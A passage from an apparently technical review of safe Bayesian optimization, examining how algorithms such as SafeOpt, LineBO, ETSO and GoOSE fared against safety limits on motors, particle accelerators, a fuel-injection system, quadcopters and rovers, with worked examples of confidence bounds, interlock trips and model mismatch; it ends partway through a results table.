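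The distinction between soft and hard limits is reasonable for judging whether the motor was in danger, since a slow response does no harm to a motor on a test bench. It is less helpful for judging whether the algorithm's confidence bounds were reliable. SafeCtrlBO certifies a setting only if the lower bounds for all three quantities satisfy their limits, and it calculates all three bounds in the same way with the same β. SafeOpt's guarantee covers every limit given to the algorithm, soft or hard.

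The paper's formal safety condition gives the defence some support. It requires a probability of at least 1 − δ that every trial satisfies the safety functions gᵢ, and the performance score has its own symbol, f. Read literally, the condition covers steady-state error and the control signal but not performance. But if a performance value was truly below the threshold, the confidence bounds for f failed at a setting the algorithm had certified. The researchers used the same method to build the bounds for the control signal, so a failure for f is a reason to doubt those too.

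The strength of this reason depends on why the performance bounds failed, and the performance score may be unusually hard to model. Suppose the motor overshoots and then oscillates, with one late swing peaking at 1.9 per cent from the final speed. That swing is within the 2 per cent band, so the motor counts as settled before it begins. A slightly higher gain raises the peak to 2.1 per cent, and the settling time jumps to the end of the swing. If that is 0.3 seconds later, the score drops by 6 points. SafeCtrlBO's Gaussian kernel describes only smooth functions, so a function with such a jump has no finite RKHS norm under it. The control-signal energy has no comparable jump, and its bounds may have been much better. A count for each constraint would help to show whether they were.

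The word "most" also implies that some breaches did not involve performance. Those must have involved steady-state error or the control signal, which the researchers chose to represent stability and excessive current. Yet they conclude that SafeCtrlBO achieves its efficiency "without violating current, voltage, or stability limits". Both statements could be true if the conclusion refers to the physical ratings of the motor and its electronics, and the limits entered into the algorithm were stricter. The paper gives neither the ratings nor the peak currents, so a reader can't check this.

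Wang and colleagues also say they complement the statistical guarantee with conventional hardware interlocks, which work independently of the learning algorithm and stop the machine when it crosses a limit. They don't report whether an interlock ever tripped. If one did, the absence of damage would be due to the interlock rather than to SafeCtrlBO. A record of no trips would be useful evidence that the breaches were mild.

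The timing of the breaches fits the way SafeCtrlBO explores, but it also suggests that the risk was high at the edge of the safe set. Expansion took up 15 trials in each run, or 75 of the 500. If "mainly" means more than half, at least 20 of the 39 breaches fell in those 75 trials. That is at least 27 breaches per 100 trials during expansion, compared with at most 4.5 afterwards and 7.8 overall.

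In a rough calculation with a correct GP and β set to 2, a setting whose lower bound just touches a limit has a 2.3 per cent chance that its true value lies beyond the limit. If measurement noise has a standard deviation equal to the GP's uncertainty at that setting, the chance of a reading beyond the limit is about 8 per cent. Even if all three limits were this close on every expansion trial, there would be about 24 breaches per 100 trials. The motor had at least 27, and it is unlikely that all three limits were so close every time. Either the noise was larger than assumed here or the confidence bounds were too narrow.

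The choice of kernel variances could have contributed to the violations. Wang and colleagues assigned large variances to the speed controller's gains, moderate ones to the q-axis gains and small ones to the d-axis gains, according to how strongly each pair affects the motor's response. The d-axis gains have little effect on speed but can have a considerable effect on current. If the researchers used the same ranking in the GP for the control signal, that GP would have underestimated the effect of changing the d-axis gains and made overconfident predictions when they changed. The paper doesn't state whether the ranking was the same for all three quantities, and it gives no numerical variances or lengthscales for the motor.

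### No violations in simulation

Before the motor experiments, Wang and colleagues tested the algorithms on three standard mathematical functions with 2, 6 and 10 inputs. The only limit on each function was a minimum value that the algorithm had to stay above. Every algorithm completed 100 runs on each function, starting from a random safe point, with 150 trials per run on the two-input function and 200 on the others. None of the six safe algorithms violated the limit in its 55,000 trials.

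For comparison, the researchers ran DuMBO, an algorithm that ignores safety limits. It broke the limit 1,009 times on the two-input function (7 per cent of its trials), 3,820 times on the six-input function (19 per cent) and 12,557 times on the ten-input function (63 per cent). The safe algorithms therefore did avoid a real risk of violations.

The simulations statistically support δ = 0.05. With no violations in 100 independent runs on one function, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of a violation per run is about 3 per cent. But this support applies only to these functions and model settings. On the functions that Fiedler and colleagues simulated, the same β of 2 led to violations in more than a quarter of SafeOpt's runs.

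Wang and colleagues seem to have chosen a cautious model for at least one of their functions. The ten-input function, exp(−4‖x‖²), is a smooth bump with the same shape as a Gaussian kernel with a lengthscale of about 0.35, but the GP had a lengthscale of 0.2. Unless the software rescaled the inputs, the GP modeled the function as changing faster than it did, so its uncertainty grew quickly away from the tested points and the algorithm moved in small steps. Nobody could check the lengthscale for the motor this way, because there was no formula for the motor.

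Noise was also simpler in the simulations. The researchers added Gaussian noise of a known size, independent from one trial to the next, and the functions did not change between trials. On a real motor, successive trials may share a cause of error, for example if the windings warm up over several hours and their resistance rises.

The simulation and motor counts probably don't measure the same thing, either. The zeros in simulation almost certainly come from the true functions, and the motor counts from noisy readings. Some of the simulated trials must have been close to the limit, so if their violations had been counted from noisy readings, a few of the hundreds of thousands of readings would be expected to cross it. Part of the gap between zero and 139 may therefore be false alarms, but the published counts don't show how much.

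The hardware test was also much smaller, with only five runs per algorithm. Even if all five were free of violations, they would be too few to support δ = 0.05. Supporting it with 95 per cent confidence would take 59 runs without a violation. At more than four minutes per trial, those runs would require over 16 days of continuous testing for one algorithm on one motor.

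## Tests on particle accelerators and a fuel-injection system

Wang and colleagues did not report whether an interlock ever stopped their motor. Interlock trips are the best-documented result of trials on two particle accelerators in Switzerland. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) reports four trips, three caused by methods that ignored safety limits and one by a safe exploration algorithm. Researchers at Bosch studied a comparable hazard, excess pressure in a fuel-injection system. They proved a simple rule for how much risk each trial may carry, but the main setting in their experiment allowed thousands of times more risk than the rule permits.

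### The accelerators and their limits

The trials took place at the Paul Scherrer Institute, on the High-Intensity Proton Accelerator (HIPA) and on SwissFEL, an electron accelerator that produces X-ray pulses. In both, some particles stray from the beam and strike the equipment. HIPA's beam carries about 1.3 megawatts, and the protection system stops it if any one of the monitors measuring these losses exceeds its limit. Restarting takes time, and a violation may also damage the machine. At SwissFEL, the damage builds up more slowly, as stray particles demagnetize the permanent magnets in the section that generates the X-rays.

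At HIPA, the algorithms adjusted the strengths of quadrupoles, the magnets that focus the beam, to reduce a weighted sum of about 60 loss readings. Kirschner and colleagues set a limit on each of 224 signals that can stop the beam. Most were loss-monitor readings, or currents and temperatures in the collimators that trim the beam. They scaled each signal as

g = (signal − limit) / limit

With this scaling, a negative value is safe, and −0.1 means 10 per cent below the limit. If a signal had a warning level, the tests used that as the limit instead of the level that stops the beam. Such a signal could therefore exceed its limit without triggering an interlock, much as the drone could exceed its tightened speed limit without exceeding the nominal one.

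The safe algorithms were variants of LineBO, which searches along one line at a time and which Wang and colleagues later tried on their motor. Ascent LineBO samples a small neighbourhood to find the most promising direction, then searches along it. Coordinate LineBO changes one parameter at a time. Some versions limited each step to 10 per cent of the allowed range, because the accelerator's feedback systems may not keep up with abrupt changes. At low current, the run without this limit took about one and a half times as long as the run with it, because the machine needed longer to settle after each large step.

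All the safe versions used a confidence scaling β of 1. At that value, a setting whose confidence bound just touches the limit has a 16 per cent chance of violating it, even if the GP is correct. The chance is 2.3 per cent with the β of 2 used on the motor. The final configuration added a safety margin of 10 per cent of the limit.

### Interlocks at low and full current

The first experiment used a beam of 100 microamperes, about a twentieth of the production current, which left more room below the limits. The researchers moved five quadrupoles away from their usual settings and ran each algorithm from that starting point. For comparison, they ran LineBO without limits, along with two general-purpose search methods, Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES. The second experiment used the full production current and 16 quadrupoles, starting from the normal settings.

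| Beam current | Method | Uses safety limits | Interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 µA | Nelder–Mead | No | Step 12 |
| 100 µA | Ascent LineBO without limits | No | Step 19 |
| 100 µA | CMA-ES | No | None |
| 100 µA | Safe LineBO variants | Yes | None |
| 1,930 µA | CMA-ES | No | Step 50 |
| 1,930 µA | Coordinate LineBO, limited steps | Yes | Step 110 |
| 1,930 µA | Ascent LineBO, limited steps (two runs) | Yes | None |

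At low current, Nelder–Mead also broke limits on steps 2 to 4 without stopping the beam, and CMA-ES did so on step 12. Kirschner and colleagues mention no breach by the safe variants in that experiment. The fairest comparison is between ascent LineBO with and without limits, because both use the same search method. The version without limits stopped the beam within 19 steps, which suggests that modelling the limits prevented violations, although the comparison covers very few runs.

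The protection system stops the beam before the measurement is registered, so the size of the breach is unknown for all four interlocks, and the GP gets no reading at the setting where its prediction was most clearly wrong.

At full current, one of three runs by safe algorithms ended in an interlock. It happened in the coordinate LineBO run, which makes one interlock in 110 trials for that variant. With only three runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability that a run ends in an interlock is about 1 to 91 per cent. The two clean runs by ascent LineBO are weak evidence that it is safer, because if all three runs had been equally risky, a single interlock would still have fallen on the coordinate run one time in three.

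The low-current test was a poor guide to how CMA-ES would behave at full current. In that easier test, it triggered no interlock and reduced losses about as much as the safe algorithms did, but at full current it triggered an interlock that stopped the beam. The researchers noticed that its steps grew longer during the low-current run as it neared the optimum. This may have contributed to the interlock at full current, because that run began close to the optimum.

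### Why the safe algorithm stopped the beam

The full-current runs used an earlier configuration of LineBO that had no safety margin and merged the 224 limits into one by modelling only the largest of the 224 scaled signals at each setting. Merging saves computing time, since one GP replaces 224, and it is logically sound, because all the signals are within their limits exactly when the largest one is. But it leaves the other 223 values at each setting out of the GP's data.

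In an invented example with two signals, the quadrupole setting is expressed as a fraction of the allowed range, and the algorithm has tried the first three settings.

| Setting | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 (untried) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Signal B | −0.95 | −0.75 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Largest signal | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | +0.10 |

Signal B is rising fast, but the largest signal has not changed. With the kernel that Kirschner and colleagues used and a noise standard deviation of 0.02, a GP fitted to the largest signal predicts −0.28 at the untried setting, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The upper bound is −0.11, so the algorithm certifies a setting that would stop the beam. A GP fitted to signal B alone predicts −0.09 with the same standard deviation. Its upper bound is +0.09, so the algorithm rejects the setting.

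Kirschner and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the interlock. One is this kind of modelling error. The largest of many signals is less smooth than the individual signals, so the confidence bounds may have been invalid. The other explanation is noise in a monitor that was already very close to its limit. They could not tell which was right because the decisive measurement was missing.

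The paper recommends a larger margin and shorter lengthscales. The low-current experiment had used more conservative settings of this kind and modelled all 224 limits separately. The paper reports no full-current run with that configuration, so the published results don't show whether it would have avoided the interlock. The abstract describes tuning "up to 16 parameters subject to 224 constraints", which is accurate in the sense that the merged limit covered all 224 signals. However, the run with 16 parameters used a single safety GP, and the runs with 224 safety GPs tuned five parameters.

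The paper also gives no count of operator interventions, although people did much to keep the trials safe. System experts helped choose the allowed range of each parameter so that a small change would not suddenly push a signal to a critical value. During each line search, the software plotted the predicted safe region for them to check, and the researchers advise switching to more cautious settings if the algorithm tries points close to a limit. If a trial shows that a certified setting was unsafe, the GP may no longer certify anything within one short step. In that case, they advise returning to an earlier safe point and restarting. Without a log of what the experts changed, readers cannot separate the algorithm's contribution to safety from theirs.

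### SwissFEL in 2019 and 2022

LineBO was first tested on SwissFEL. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019), by largely the same group, introduced the method to apply SafeOpt to many parameters. The paper reports tuning up to 40 SwissFEL parameters while satisfying the machine's safe operation constraints.

In the 2022 trial, the algorithms adjusted target positions for the beam to increase the intensity of the X-ray pulses. The number of parameters is 10 in the text but 24 in the caption of the results figure. Kirschner and colleagues combined 16 loss monitors into one limit and observed no losses during the optimization.

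This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because CMA-ES ran in the same experiment without using the limit, and the statement does not exclude it. If CMA-ES also caused no losses, changing the chosen parameters probably could not bring the machine near its limit, so there were no violations for a safe algorithm to prevent.

### A pressure limit on fuel injection

*Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong, 2024) is a corrected version of the 2018 Bosch study. The goal was to learn how a high-pressure fuel-injection system for car engines behaves across its whole operating range, not to find one best setting. Engine speed and an actuation signal control the pressure in the fuel rail, and a bad combination of the two can drive the pressure high enough to damage the system. The pressure limit was 18 megapascals (MPa).

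The pressure depends on recent inputs as well as current ones. The GP therefore used seven inputs: engine speed at the current and three previous time steps, and the actuation signal at the current and two previous steps. Each trial was a trajectory that ramped gradually from the current speed and actuation to new values. The researchers represented each trajectory by five points, and it is safe only if the pressure stays within the limit at all five.

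They converted each pressure ψ into a safety value

z = 1 − exp((ψ − 18)/λ)

which is zero at the limit and negative above it. The constant λ sets how sharply the value falls as the pressure approaches 18 MPa. With λ = 2 MPa, chosen only for illustration, a rise from 8 to 10 MPa lowers z by 0.01, while a rise from 16 to 18 MPa lowers it by 0.63. Readings at low pressure thus give the GP little indication of how steep the fall will be near the limit.

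The algorithm began with 25 trajectories around a point that an expert considered safe, then planned 250 more. At each step, it chose the trajectory whose outcome the GP predicted with the most uncertainty, provided the GP's probability that all five points were safe exceeded 1 − α. So α is the upper limit on each trajectory's predicted risk. As a precaution, the researchers set the safety GP to predict a mean of −2, with a standard deviation of 1, wherever it had no data. This gives any single point there only a 2.3 per cent predicted chance of being safe.

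### Dividing the risk among 250 trajectories

Zimmer and colleagues proved how to choose α for a whole run. Suppose the GP's stated uncertainty about the safety value is correct. Each chosen trajectory then has a probability of at most α of being unsafe. The probability that at least one of N trajectories is unsafe cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, which is at most Nα. To keep the failure probability for the run at or below δ, it is enough to set

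α = δ/N

The sum is a valid upper bound whether or not the trajectories are independent. For δ = 0.05 and N = 250, α is 0.0002, or one chance in 5,000 per trajectory. If a trajectory had only one point, the predicted safety value there would have to be at least 3.5 standard deviations above zero.

The experiment allowed far more risk. The caption for its main comparison gives two values of α, 0.5 and 0.8, one correcting the other. An α of 0.5 lets the algorithm run a trajectory with a predicted chance of almost 50 per cent of breaking the limit, and an α of 0.8 raises that to 80 per cent. These values are 2,500 and 4,000 times the 0.0002 that δ = 0.05 requires. Multiplied by 250 trajectories, they give upper bounds of 125 and 200 on a probability, which are useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. The theorem gives no protection for a run of this length unless α is below 0.004.

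A loose α let the algorithm explore. Zimmer and colleagues point out that an algorithm required to be 100 per cent safe would never leave its initial region, and they say the choice of α depends on how far users trust their system. They also explain that the system interrupts a trajectory when it detects pressure above the maximum, and the trajectory then counts as unsafe. An engineer who relies on such an interlock to protect the equipment may reasonably accept many interruptions in exchange for faster learning.

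The researchers also varied α and plotted the percentage of unsafe trajectories as box plots over five repetitions, but did not state the percentages in the text. The only percentage they give there is from a separate simulation with an artificial function, in which more than 40 per cent of trajectories were unsafe on average when they removed the safety condition.

### What the correction changed, and whether a rig was involved

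The corrected version includes new plots for the injection system because, according to a note, both the evaluation and the plot "contained inconsistencies", which the note does not specify. The old plots remain alongside the new ones, so anyone quoting a violation rate from this study needs to check which version it comes from. The corrected version also fixes a theorem about how quickly the GP's uncertainty shrinks, but leaves the safety theorem and its α = δ/N rule unchanged.

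It is unclear whether any of the 250 trajectories ran on physical hardware. Zimmer and colleagues refer to measuring the rail pressure and interrupting the physical system, which suggests a test rig, but their evaluation method suggests a computer model. To assess how much of the safe region the algorithm had found, they drew 2,000 random trajectories from the whole input space and checked whether each was safe. On a real system without a prior model, this would have meant deliberately exceeding 18 MPa many times.

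Later work by some of the same researchers strengthens this suspicion. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer (2024), in *Future-aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes*, calculated the rail pressure with a formula in their code that takes the same seven inputs as the 2018 GP. Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*, adapted the 2018 study's code for what they describe as simulated experiments. This isn't proof, because engineers could have derived the formula from rig data. But the 2018 study can't confidently be counted as a hardware test, and its violations may all have been simulated.

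### Tightening α in simulation

Tebbe and colleagues examined the case where α is small. Estimating the probability that a whole trajectory is safe normally means drawing many random functions from the GP and counting how many break the limit. For a trajectory close to the threshold, the number of draws needed grows in proportion to 1/α, so a small α slows the algorithm. Their method instead estimates the median of the worst value along the trajectory, which takes far fewer draws, and uses that median in an inequality that bounds the probability of extreme values.

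Each method ran for a fixed computing time, and the unsafe points in its data were then counted using the true function. The table shows averages over ten runs for the method that relies on the inequality alone. The third column is α multiplied by the number of trajectories, which is an upper limit on the expected number of unsafe trajectories per run if the GP is right.

| α | Trajectories per run | Unsafe trajectories expected, at most | Unsafe points found |
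|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 111.0 | 11.1 | 16.7 |
| 0.01 | 129.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.001 | 131.1 | 0.13 | 7.8 |

Reducing α by a factor of 100 roughly halved the number of unsafe points. The last two columns aren't directly comparable, because one trajectory can contain several unsafe points. But even with an average of five points per unsafe trajectory, 7.8 points would require about 1.6 unsafe trajectories, or 12 times the expected maximum. The three other methods averaged between 1.2 and 10.8 unsafe points per run at α = 0.001.

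Sensor noise can't explain the excess, because the count uses true values. An error in calculating the GP's probability is also unlikely, since Tebbe and colleagues proved that their method rarely misjudges it. The most likely cause is that the GP was overconfident about the rail pressure. On a simpler test function, none of the four methods produced an unsafe point at α = 0.01. With an overconfident GP, setting α to 0.0002 under the Bosch rule would not have been enough to secure δ = 0.05, because the rule correctly divides up the risk that the GP predicts but doesn't account for risk that it misses.

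### High percentages of safe points

Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer compared two ways of choosing the next measurement in the same rail-pressure problem. Choosing the point with the greatest current uncertainty gave 97.5 per cent safe points. Their own method, which also tries to reduce uncertainty about future behaviour, gave 99.2 per cent, although a table of averages over five runs lists 99.0. Both algorithms required the predicted pressure plus two standard deviations to stay below the limit, which corresponds to a 97.7 per cent chance of safety at a single point. The researchers therefore called both results "satisfying".

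Each run had 1,000 steps, so these rates mean about 25 and 8 unsafe points per run. On a physical injection system, each of those points could have triggered an interlock. Under the Bosch rule, a failure probability of 0.05 for the whole run would require α = 0.00005 per point, but two standard deviations imply 0.023. The results are good by the researchers' own standard, but they fall far short of a SafeOpt-style guarantee.

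Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer also explain why even 97.7 per cent is not guaranteed. That figure applies to points drawn independently at random, but the algorithm picks points for the information they offer, and those may be riskier than average. The same caution applies to the Bosch theorem, whose premise has to hold for the trajectories the algorithm selects.

The simulation included a recovery procedure modelled on real practice. After an unsafe measurement, the algorithm jumped back to the region that the researchers had declared safe at the start, where the pressure soon settles. The jump itself can be unsafe because it may be a large, sudden change.

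Large changes also led to more unsafe points during normal exploration. When the researchers doubled the maximum step between consecutive points, the share of safe points fell from 97.5 to 90.3 per cent for the method based on current uncertainty, and from 99.0 to 93.3 per cent for their own. The pressure limit and the required two standard deviations stayed the same, but the larger steps caused stronger dynamic effects in the simulated fuel rail.

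## Robots and vehicles facing dynamics the model left out

Safety can depend on more than the chosen setting. In the fuel-rail simulation it also depended on step size, and on a real robot it can depend on wind, payload, wear, battery charge, delays and the state in which a trial begins. SafeOpt's theorem assumes a fixed safety function, so even if the confidence bounds are correct for the conditions in which the engineer collected the data, the algorithm can classify a setting as safe when it is dangerous under current conditions.

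### A correct bound in the wrong conditions

Suppose the drone from the earlier example has flown 25 times indoors at one gain, where its true safety margin is 0.2. Each reading has a noise standard deviation of 0.1, so after 25 flights the GP's uncertainty about the margin is 0.02. With β = 2, the bounds run from about 0.16 to 0.24. They contain the true value, and the gain is safe.

Then someone opens the hangar door, and a steady draught lowers the safety function by 0.3, so the margin at the same gain is now −0.1. The margin is a function g(a, w) of the gain a and the condition w, but all the data come from still air, so the guarantee holds only there. β would have had to be above 10 to exclude this gain, and even that would not have been enough after more flights in still air.

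New readings correct the error slowly, especially when the engineer has tested the gain many times in the old conditions. After one flight in the draught with a reading of −0.1, the GP combines it with the 25 older readings and predicts a margin of 0.19, with a lower bound of 0.15, so the gain stays in the certified set. If every further reading is also −0.1, the drone makes 35 unsafe flights before the lower bound falls below zero. With only four earlier flights in still air, three unsafe flights would be enough.

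### Quadcopter crashes after a mid-run change

In *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023) used algorithms to tune four gains of the controller that regulates a small quadcopter's position. Partway through each run, they multiplied the gains of a second controller, which regulates the vehicle's tilt, by a constant factor. This has the same effect as giving the tilt controller a wrong value for the vehicle's moment of inertia, its resistance to rotation.

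They compared two versions of SafeOpt with their own algorithm, Event-Triggered SafeOpt (ETSO). One version of SafeOpt explored for the whole run, while the other explored for a fixed number of trials and then flew with the best gains it had found. ETSO also stopped exploring after a fixed number of trials, but it monitored for changes and could start again from a backup controller. All three used a β of 2.

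| Algorithm | Crashes in simulation (tilt gains × 0.65) | Crashes on hardware (tilt gains × 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, exploring throughout | 50 of 50 runs | 2 of 10 runs |
| SafeOpt, exploring for a fixed time | None | 2 of 10 runs |
| ETSO | None | None |

In simulation, SafeOpt kept exploring with certificates from before the change, and every run ended in a crash. On hardware, the change was more severe but crashes were less frequent. One likely reason is that the hardware runs were shorter. Battery life limited them to 20 flights, with at most 11 after the change, while the simulated runs had 60 trials.

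The two hardware crashes of the version that had stopped exploring are more surprising, since it was no longer trying new gains. Holzapfel and colleagues observe that the gains used on one flight affected the next, despite a pause between them. That would mean the model left out the influence of the starting state as well as that of the changed tilt controller.

The hardware result is weak evidence that ETSO is safer. If ETSO also flew ten runs and all three algorithms were equally likely to crash, all four crashes would occur with the two SafeOpt versions about 18 per cent of the time. Ten runs without a crash are compatible with a crash probability of up to 26 per cent per run.

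The table also counts crashes, not violations of the limit the algorithms used. That limit was a minimum tracking performance, set relative to the backup controller, and the paper doesn't report how often flights fell below it. In two other hardware tests, the researchers changed the flight path instead of the tilt controller, and they mention no crashes.

### Detecting a change from the readings

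ETSO detects a change by comparing each reading with the GP's prediction. If y is the reading at gain a, the theoretical version of its test declares a change when

|y − μ(a)| > c·(σ(a) + s)

where s is the noise standard deviation and c grows slowly with the number of trials since the last reset. Holzapfel and colleagues found this threshold too high in practice, because it could miss changes late in a run. They replaced the term in brackets with ¾σ(a) + ¼s.

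The adjustment greatly improves detection for the drone in the draught. At its 26th flight, a common formula for c gives about 4.5 if the user allows a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm over the whole run. The theoretical threshold is then 0.54, and a drop of 0.3 in the margin would exceed it on only about one flight in a hundred. The practical threshold is 0.18, which the same drop would exceed on almost nine flights in ten. It also produces a false alarm on about 8 per cent of flights when nothing has changed. A false alarm takes up exploration time but doesn't endanger the drone, provided the backup controller is safe.

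When ETSO detects a change, it discards all data except the latest reading, flies the backup controller and begins exploring again. It also recalculates the performance limit from the backup controller's result. If the new conditions make every controller worse, the limit becomes looser, so a run can stay within all its limits even though the permitted performance has fallen.

A test of this kind cannot protect the flight on which the change first appears, because it detects the change from that flight's reading. The safety proof for ETSO therefore assumes that the gains in use when the change occurs do not crash the vehicle in the new conditions, that the test detects every change that matters, and that the backup controller is safe in all conditions. Holzapfel and colleagues acknowledge that some systems may not meet the assumptions about the change, and suggest adding methods that prevent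 crashes during a trial.

Detection is also least sensitive during exploration, because SafeOpt favours uncertain settings, where a large σ(a) raises the detection threshold. In all the published experiments, the change came after ETSO had stopped exploring and was using well-tested gains, which made detection easier. The results therefore don't show how well ETSO handles a change during exploration.

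### Adding the changed condition to the GP

Engineers who can measure the changing condition can instead give it to the GP as an extra input, or context variable. König, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) tested this on a motor-driven rotary axis in *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization*. They used GoOSE, a relative of SafeOpt that expands the certified set only when it needs to check a promising setting. They set limits on the largest position error and on vibration, measured as the largest peak in the frequency spectrum of the motor's torque.

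In the first hardware test, the researchers changed a gain in another part of the controller four times, 50 trials apart, and entered its value as the context. In the second, they wrapped elastic bands around the axis to add friction, and the algorithm estimated the change from the average torque. They report no violation of either limit in either test.

König and colleagues then repeated the first test without the context variable. This time, some settings broke a limit after the gain had changed, because the algorithm had certified similar settings before the change. They say that safety was "mostly maintained" while the performance limit was violated. They summarize ten experiments but don't give the number of violations, so the paper supports only the qualitative conclusion that the context variable prevented violations.

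Their simulation of a changing load shows how a harmless change can lead to a later violation. The axis carried its normal load for the first 100 trials. The researchers then doubled its moment of inertia for 100 trials, which damped vibration and made aggressive gains safe. Without a context variable, the algorithm added those gains to its certified set. When the normal load returned, the gains were no longer safe, and the algorithm broke both limits several times. The GP's data also contained contradictory readings for similar settings, which its noise model couldn't account for, so its confidence bounds deteriorated. With the context variable, none of the ten repetitions contained a violation.

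A gradual change also led to unsafe trials in another simulation, where the damping of the axis rose by 0.1 per cent of its initial value per trial. The version of the algorithm without a context variable chose its best setting from only the last 30 trials, but its GP still used all the older readings. As the damping rose, the algorithm returned to settings that were no longer safe. When the researchers added time to the kernel, so that older readings counted for less, they saw no violations.

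Adding a context variable requires an assumption about how similar two conditions are. König and colleagues multiply the kernel for the settings by a second kernel for the context. Suppose one flight of the unladen drone gives a margin of 1.5, and the engineer then attaches a camera. If the context kernel assigns a correlation of 0.5 to flights with and without the camera, the GP predicts a margin of 0.74 with the camera and a standard deviation of 0.87. With β = 2, the lower bound is −0.99, so the algorithm doesn't certify the gain. With a correlation of 0.95, the lower bound is 0.76, and the algorithm certifies the gain before the drone has flown with the camera. If the camera reduces the margin to below zero, the first such flight will break the limit.

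### Changing payloads on a precision machine

*Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems* (König, Krishnadas and colleagues, 2024) applied a faster version of GoOSE to a linear positioning axis of the kind that semiconductor manufacturers use. The safety limit applied to vibration while the axis settled after each movement. In one test of 135 trials, the researchers switched the payload between 0.4 and 2 kilograms every 15 trials. A second test had 300 trials, with random movement lengths and a payload change every 33 trials. The GP received the payload and the movement length as context variables.

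The paper reports no violations by GoOSE or by the machine's built-in tuning procedure. However, it says this when comparing the controller gains that each method finally recommended at the 0.4-kilogram payload, and it gives no violation count for the trials that GoOSE ran while learning. The claim is therefore more about the result of tuning than about safety during exploration, although the abstract describes the algorithm as safe.

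The third method in that comparison often broke the limit. It took the best gains from a grid of measured combinations and interpolated between them for movement lengths it had not measured. At a movement of 6 millimetres, the axis became unstable and triggered its automatic emergency stop. König and colleagues say this happened because the method had only interpolated the gains for that length and made too little allowance for disturbances. A condition between two tested conditions may therefore still be unsafe, even with the payload for which the engineers tuned the machine.

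The 2024 study also identifies computing delay as a hazard. One version of the algorithm calculates gains several trials ahead, so it needs the upcoming payloads and movements as input. If conditions change unexpectedly in the meantime, the gains may be unsafe under the new conditions. The experiment didn't test this risk because the algorithm was given all future conditions in advance.

### Checking the model during flight

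SafeOpt normally evaluates a setting after a whole trial, but a controller that checks its model several times a second can react before the robot hits something. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) describes such a check on quadrotors that had to stay between the floor and a height of 2.8 metres.

The method certifies combinations of height and vertical speed as safe, instead of controller gains. It uses a simple model of vertical flight and an assumed range for the missing force, expressed as an acceleration, to calculate the states from which the vehicle can avoid the floor and ceiling however the missing force varies within that range. A learning algorithm controls the vehicle inside this set of states, and a safety controller takes over at the edge. The safety guarantee fails if the true force lies outside the assumed range.

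The check therefore keeps recalculating the probability that the force at the current state is within the range. Suppose the range is the 95 per cent interval of a GP with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 metre per second squared, which runs from −1.96 to 1.96. If new readings shift the mean to 1.5 and leave the standard deviation unchanged, the probability that the force is within the old range drops to 68 per cent. If the engineer has set a minimum of 80 per cent, the safety controller takes over, even though the vehicle is still inside the certified set. This effectively excludes part of that set until new readings bring the probability back up to the minimum.

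The researchers tested this by switching on a fan near the ground about 45 seconds into the flight. They had assumed a range of ±2 metres per second squared for the missing force, which was generous for normal flight. The airflow made the vehicle's other controllers work harder, which disturbed its vertical motion. The quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly without the check, but with it the vehicle detected the mismatch and stayed away from the affected area. The paper shows one flight of each kind and gives no violation rate, but the cause is unusually clear because the researchers introduced the disturbance themselves and the collisions occurred where it was strongest.

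In another flight, the algorithm replaced a cautious initial range of forces with a 95 per cent interval from the GP after ten seconds of data. This made the certified set too large. The measured forces soon came close to the edge of the new range, and the safety controller intervened several times and kept the vehicle away from the ground. After 20 seconds of data, the GP gave a better estimate and a smaller certified set, and these interventions stopped. The paper reports no collision, so this was a near miss in which the check detected an invalid model.

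Calculating the revised certified set took about two seconds. A quadrotor in free fall drops 2.8 metres in less than 0.8 seconds, so the vehicle needs a faster check while it waits for the new set. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) cut the average calculation time from 2.60 to 0.13 seconds in a quadcopter simulation where the disturbance did not shift. But collecting data and fitting the GP took most of the time between updates, so the faster calculation only slightly shortened the time the vehicle relied on an old model.

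The quadrotor's check also covers only the current state. A stronger version would calculate the probability that the model is right throughout a region around the vehicle, but the numerical methods of 2017 could handle only about 25 points at once. The local check can therefore react to a fan once the readings show its effect, but it offers no guarantee about airflow the vehicle has not yet reached.

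*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) also learns the missing dynamics directly, by adding a GP to a simple linear model. The controller looks for inputs that keep the system stable under the worst error the GP's bounds allow. If no such input exists, it relaxes the condition, and the paper's safety theorem no longer applies. Tonini and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. Some of their GPs were badly overconfident, so a safety check that used them could accept a model that is plainly wrong. With one common family of kernels, the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained only about 34 per cent of the test values.

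### Actions with random outcomes

A robot can also miss its target position even when the safety function stays the same. For example, a rover heading for a safe patch of ground may skid into a crater beside it. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) uses a GP to predict how safe each position is, but also accounts for where the robot might end up after each action. In the strictest version, a position counts as safe only if the robot can reach it and return without any possible skid taking it into danger.

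They compared this method with a version of GoOSE that assumes every action has its intended result. In the first simulation, the rover reached its intended square only 35 per cent of the time and otherwise landed on one of two diagonal neighbours. In the second, it moved continuously, and each step of 0.5 had a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.32 in each direction. In the third, a robot arm had to push through a group of objects without tilting any more than about 18 degrees.

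| Simulation | Runs per method | Runs with a violation, GoOSE | Runs with a violation, Safe Stochastic Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover on a grid | 80 | 65% | 0% |
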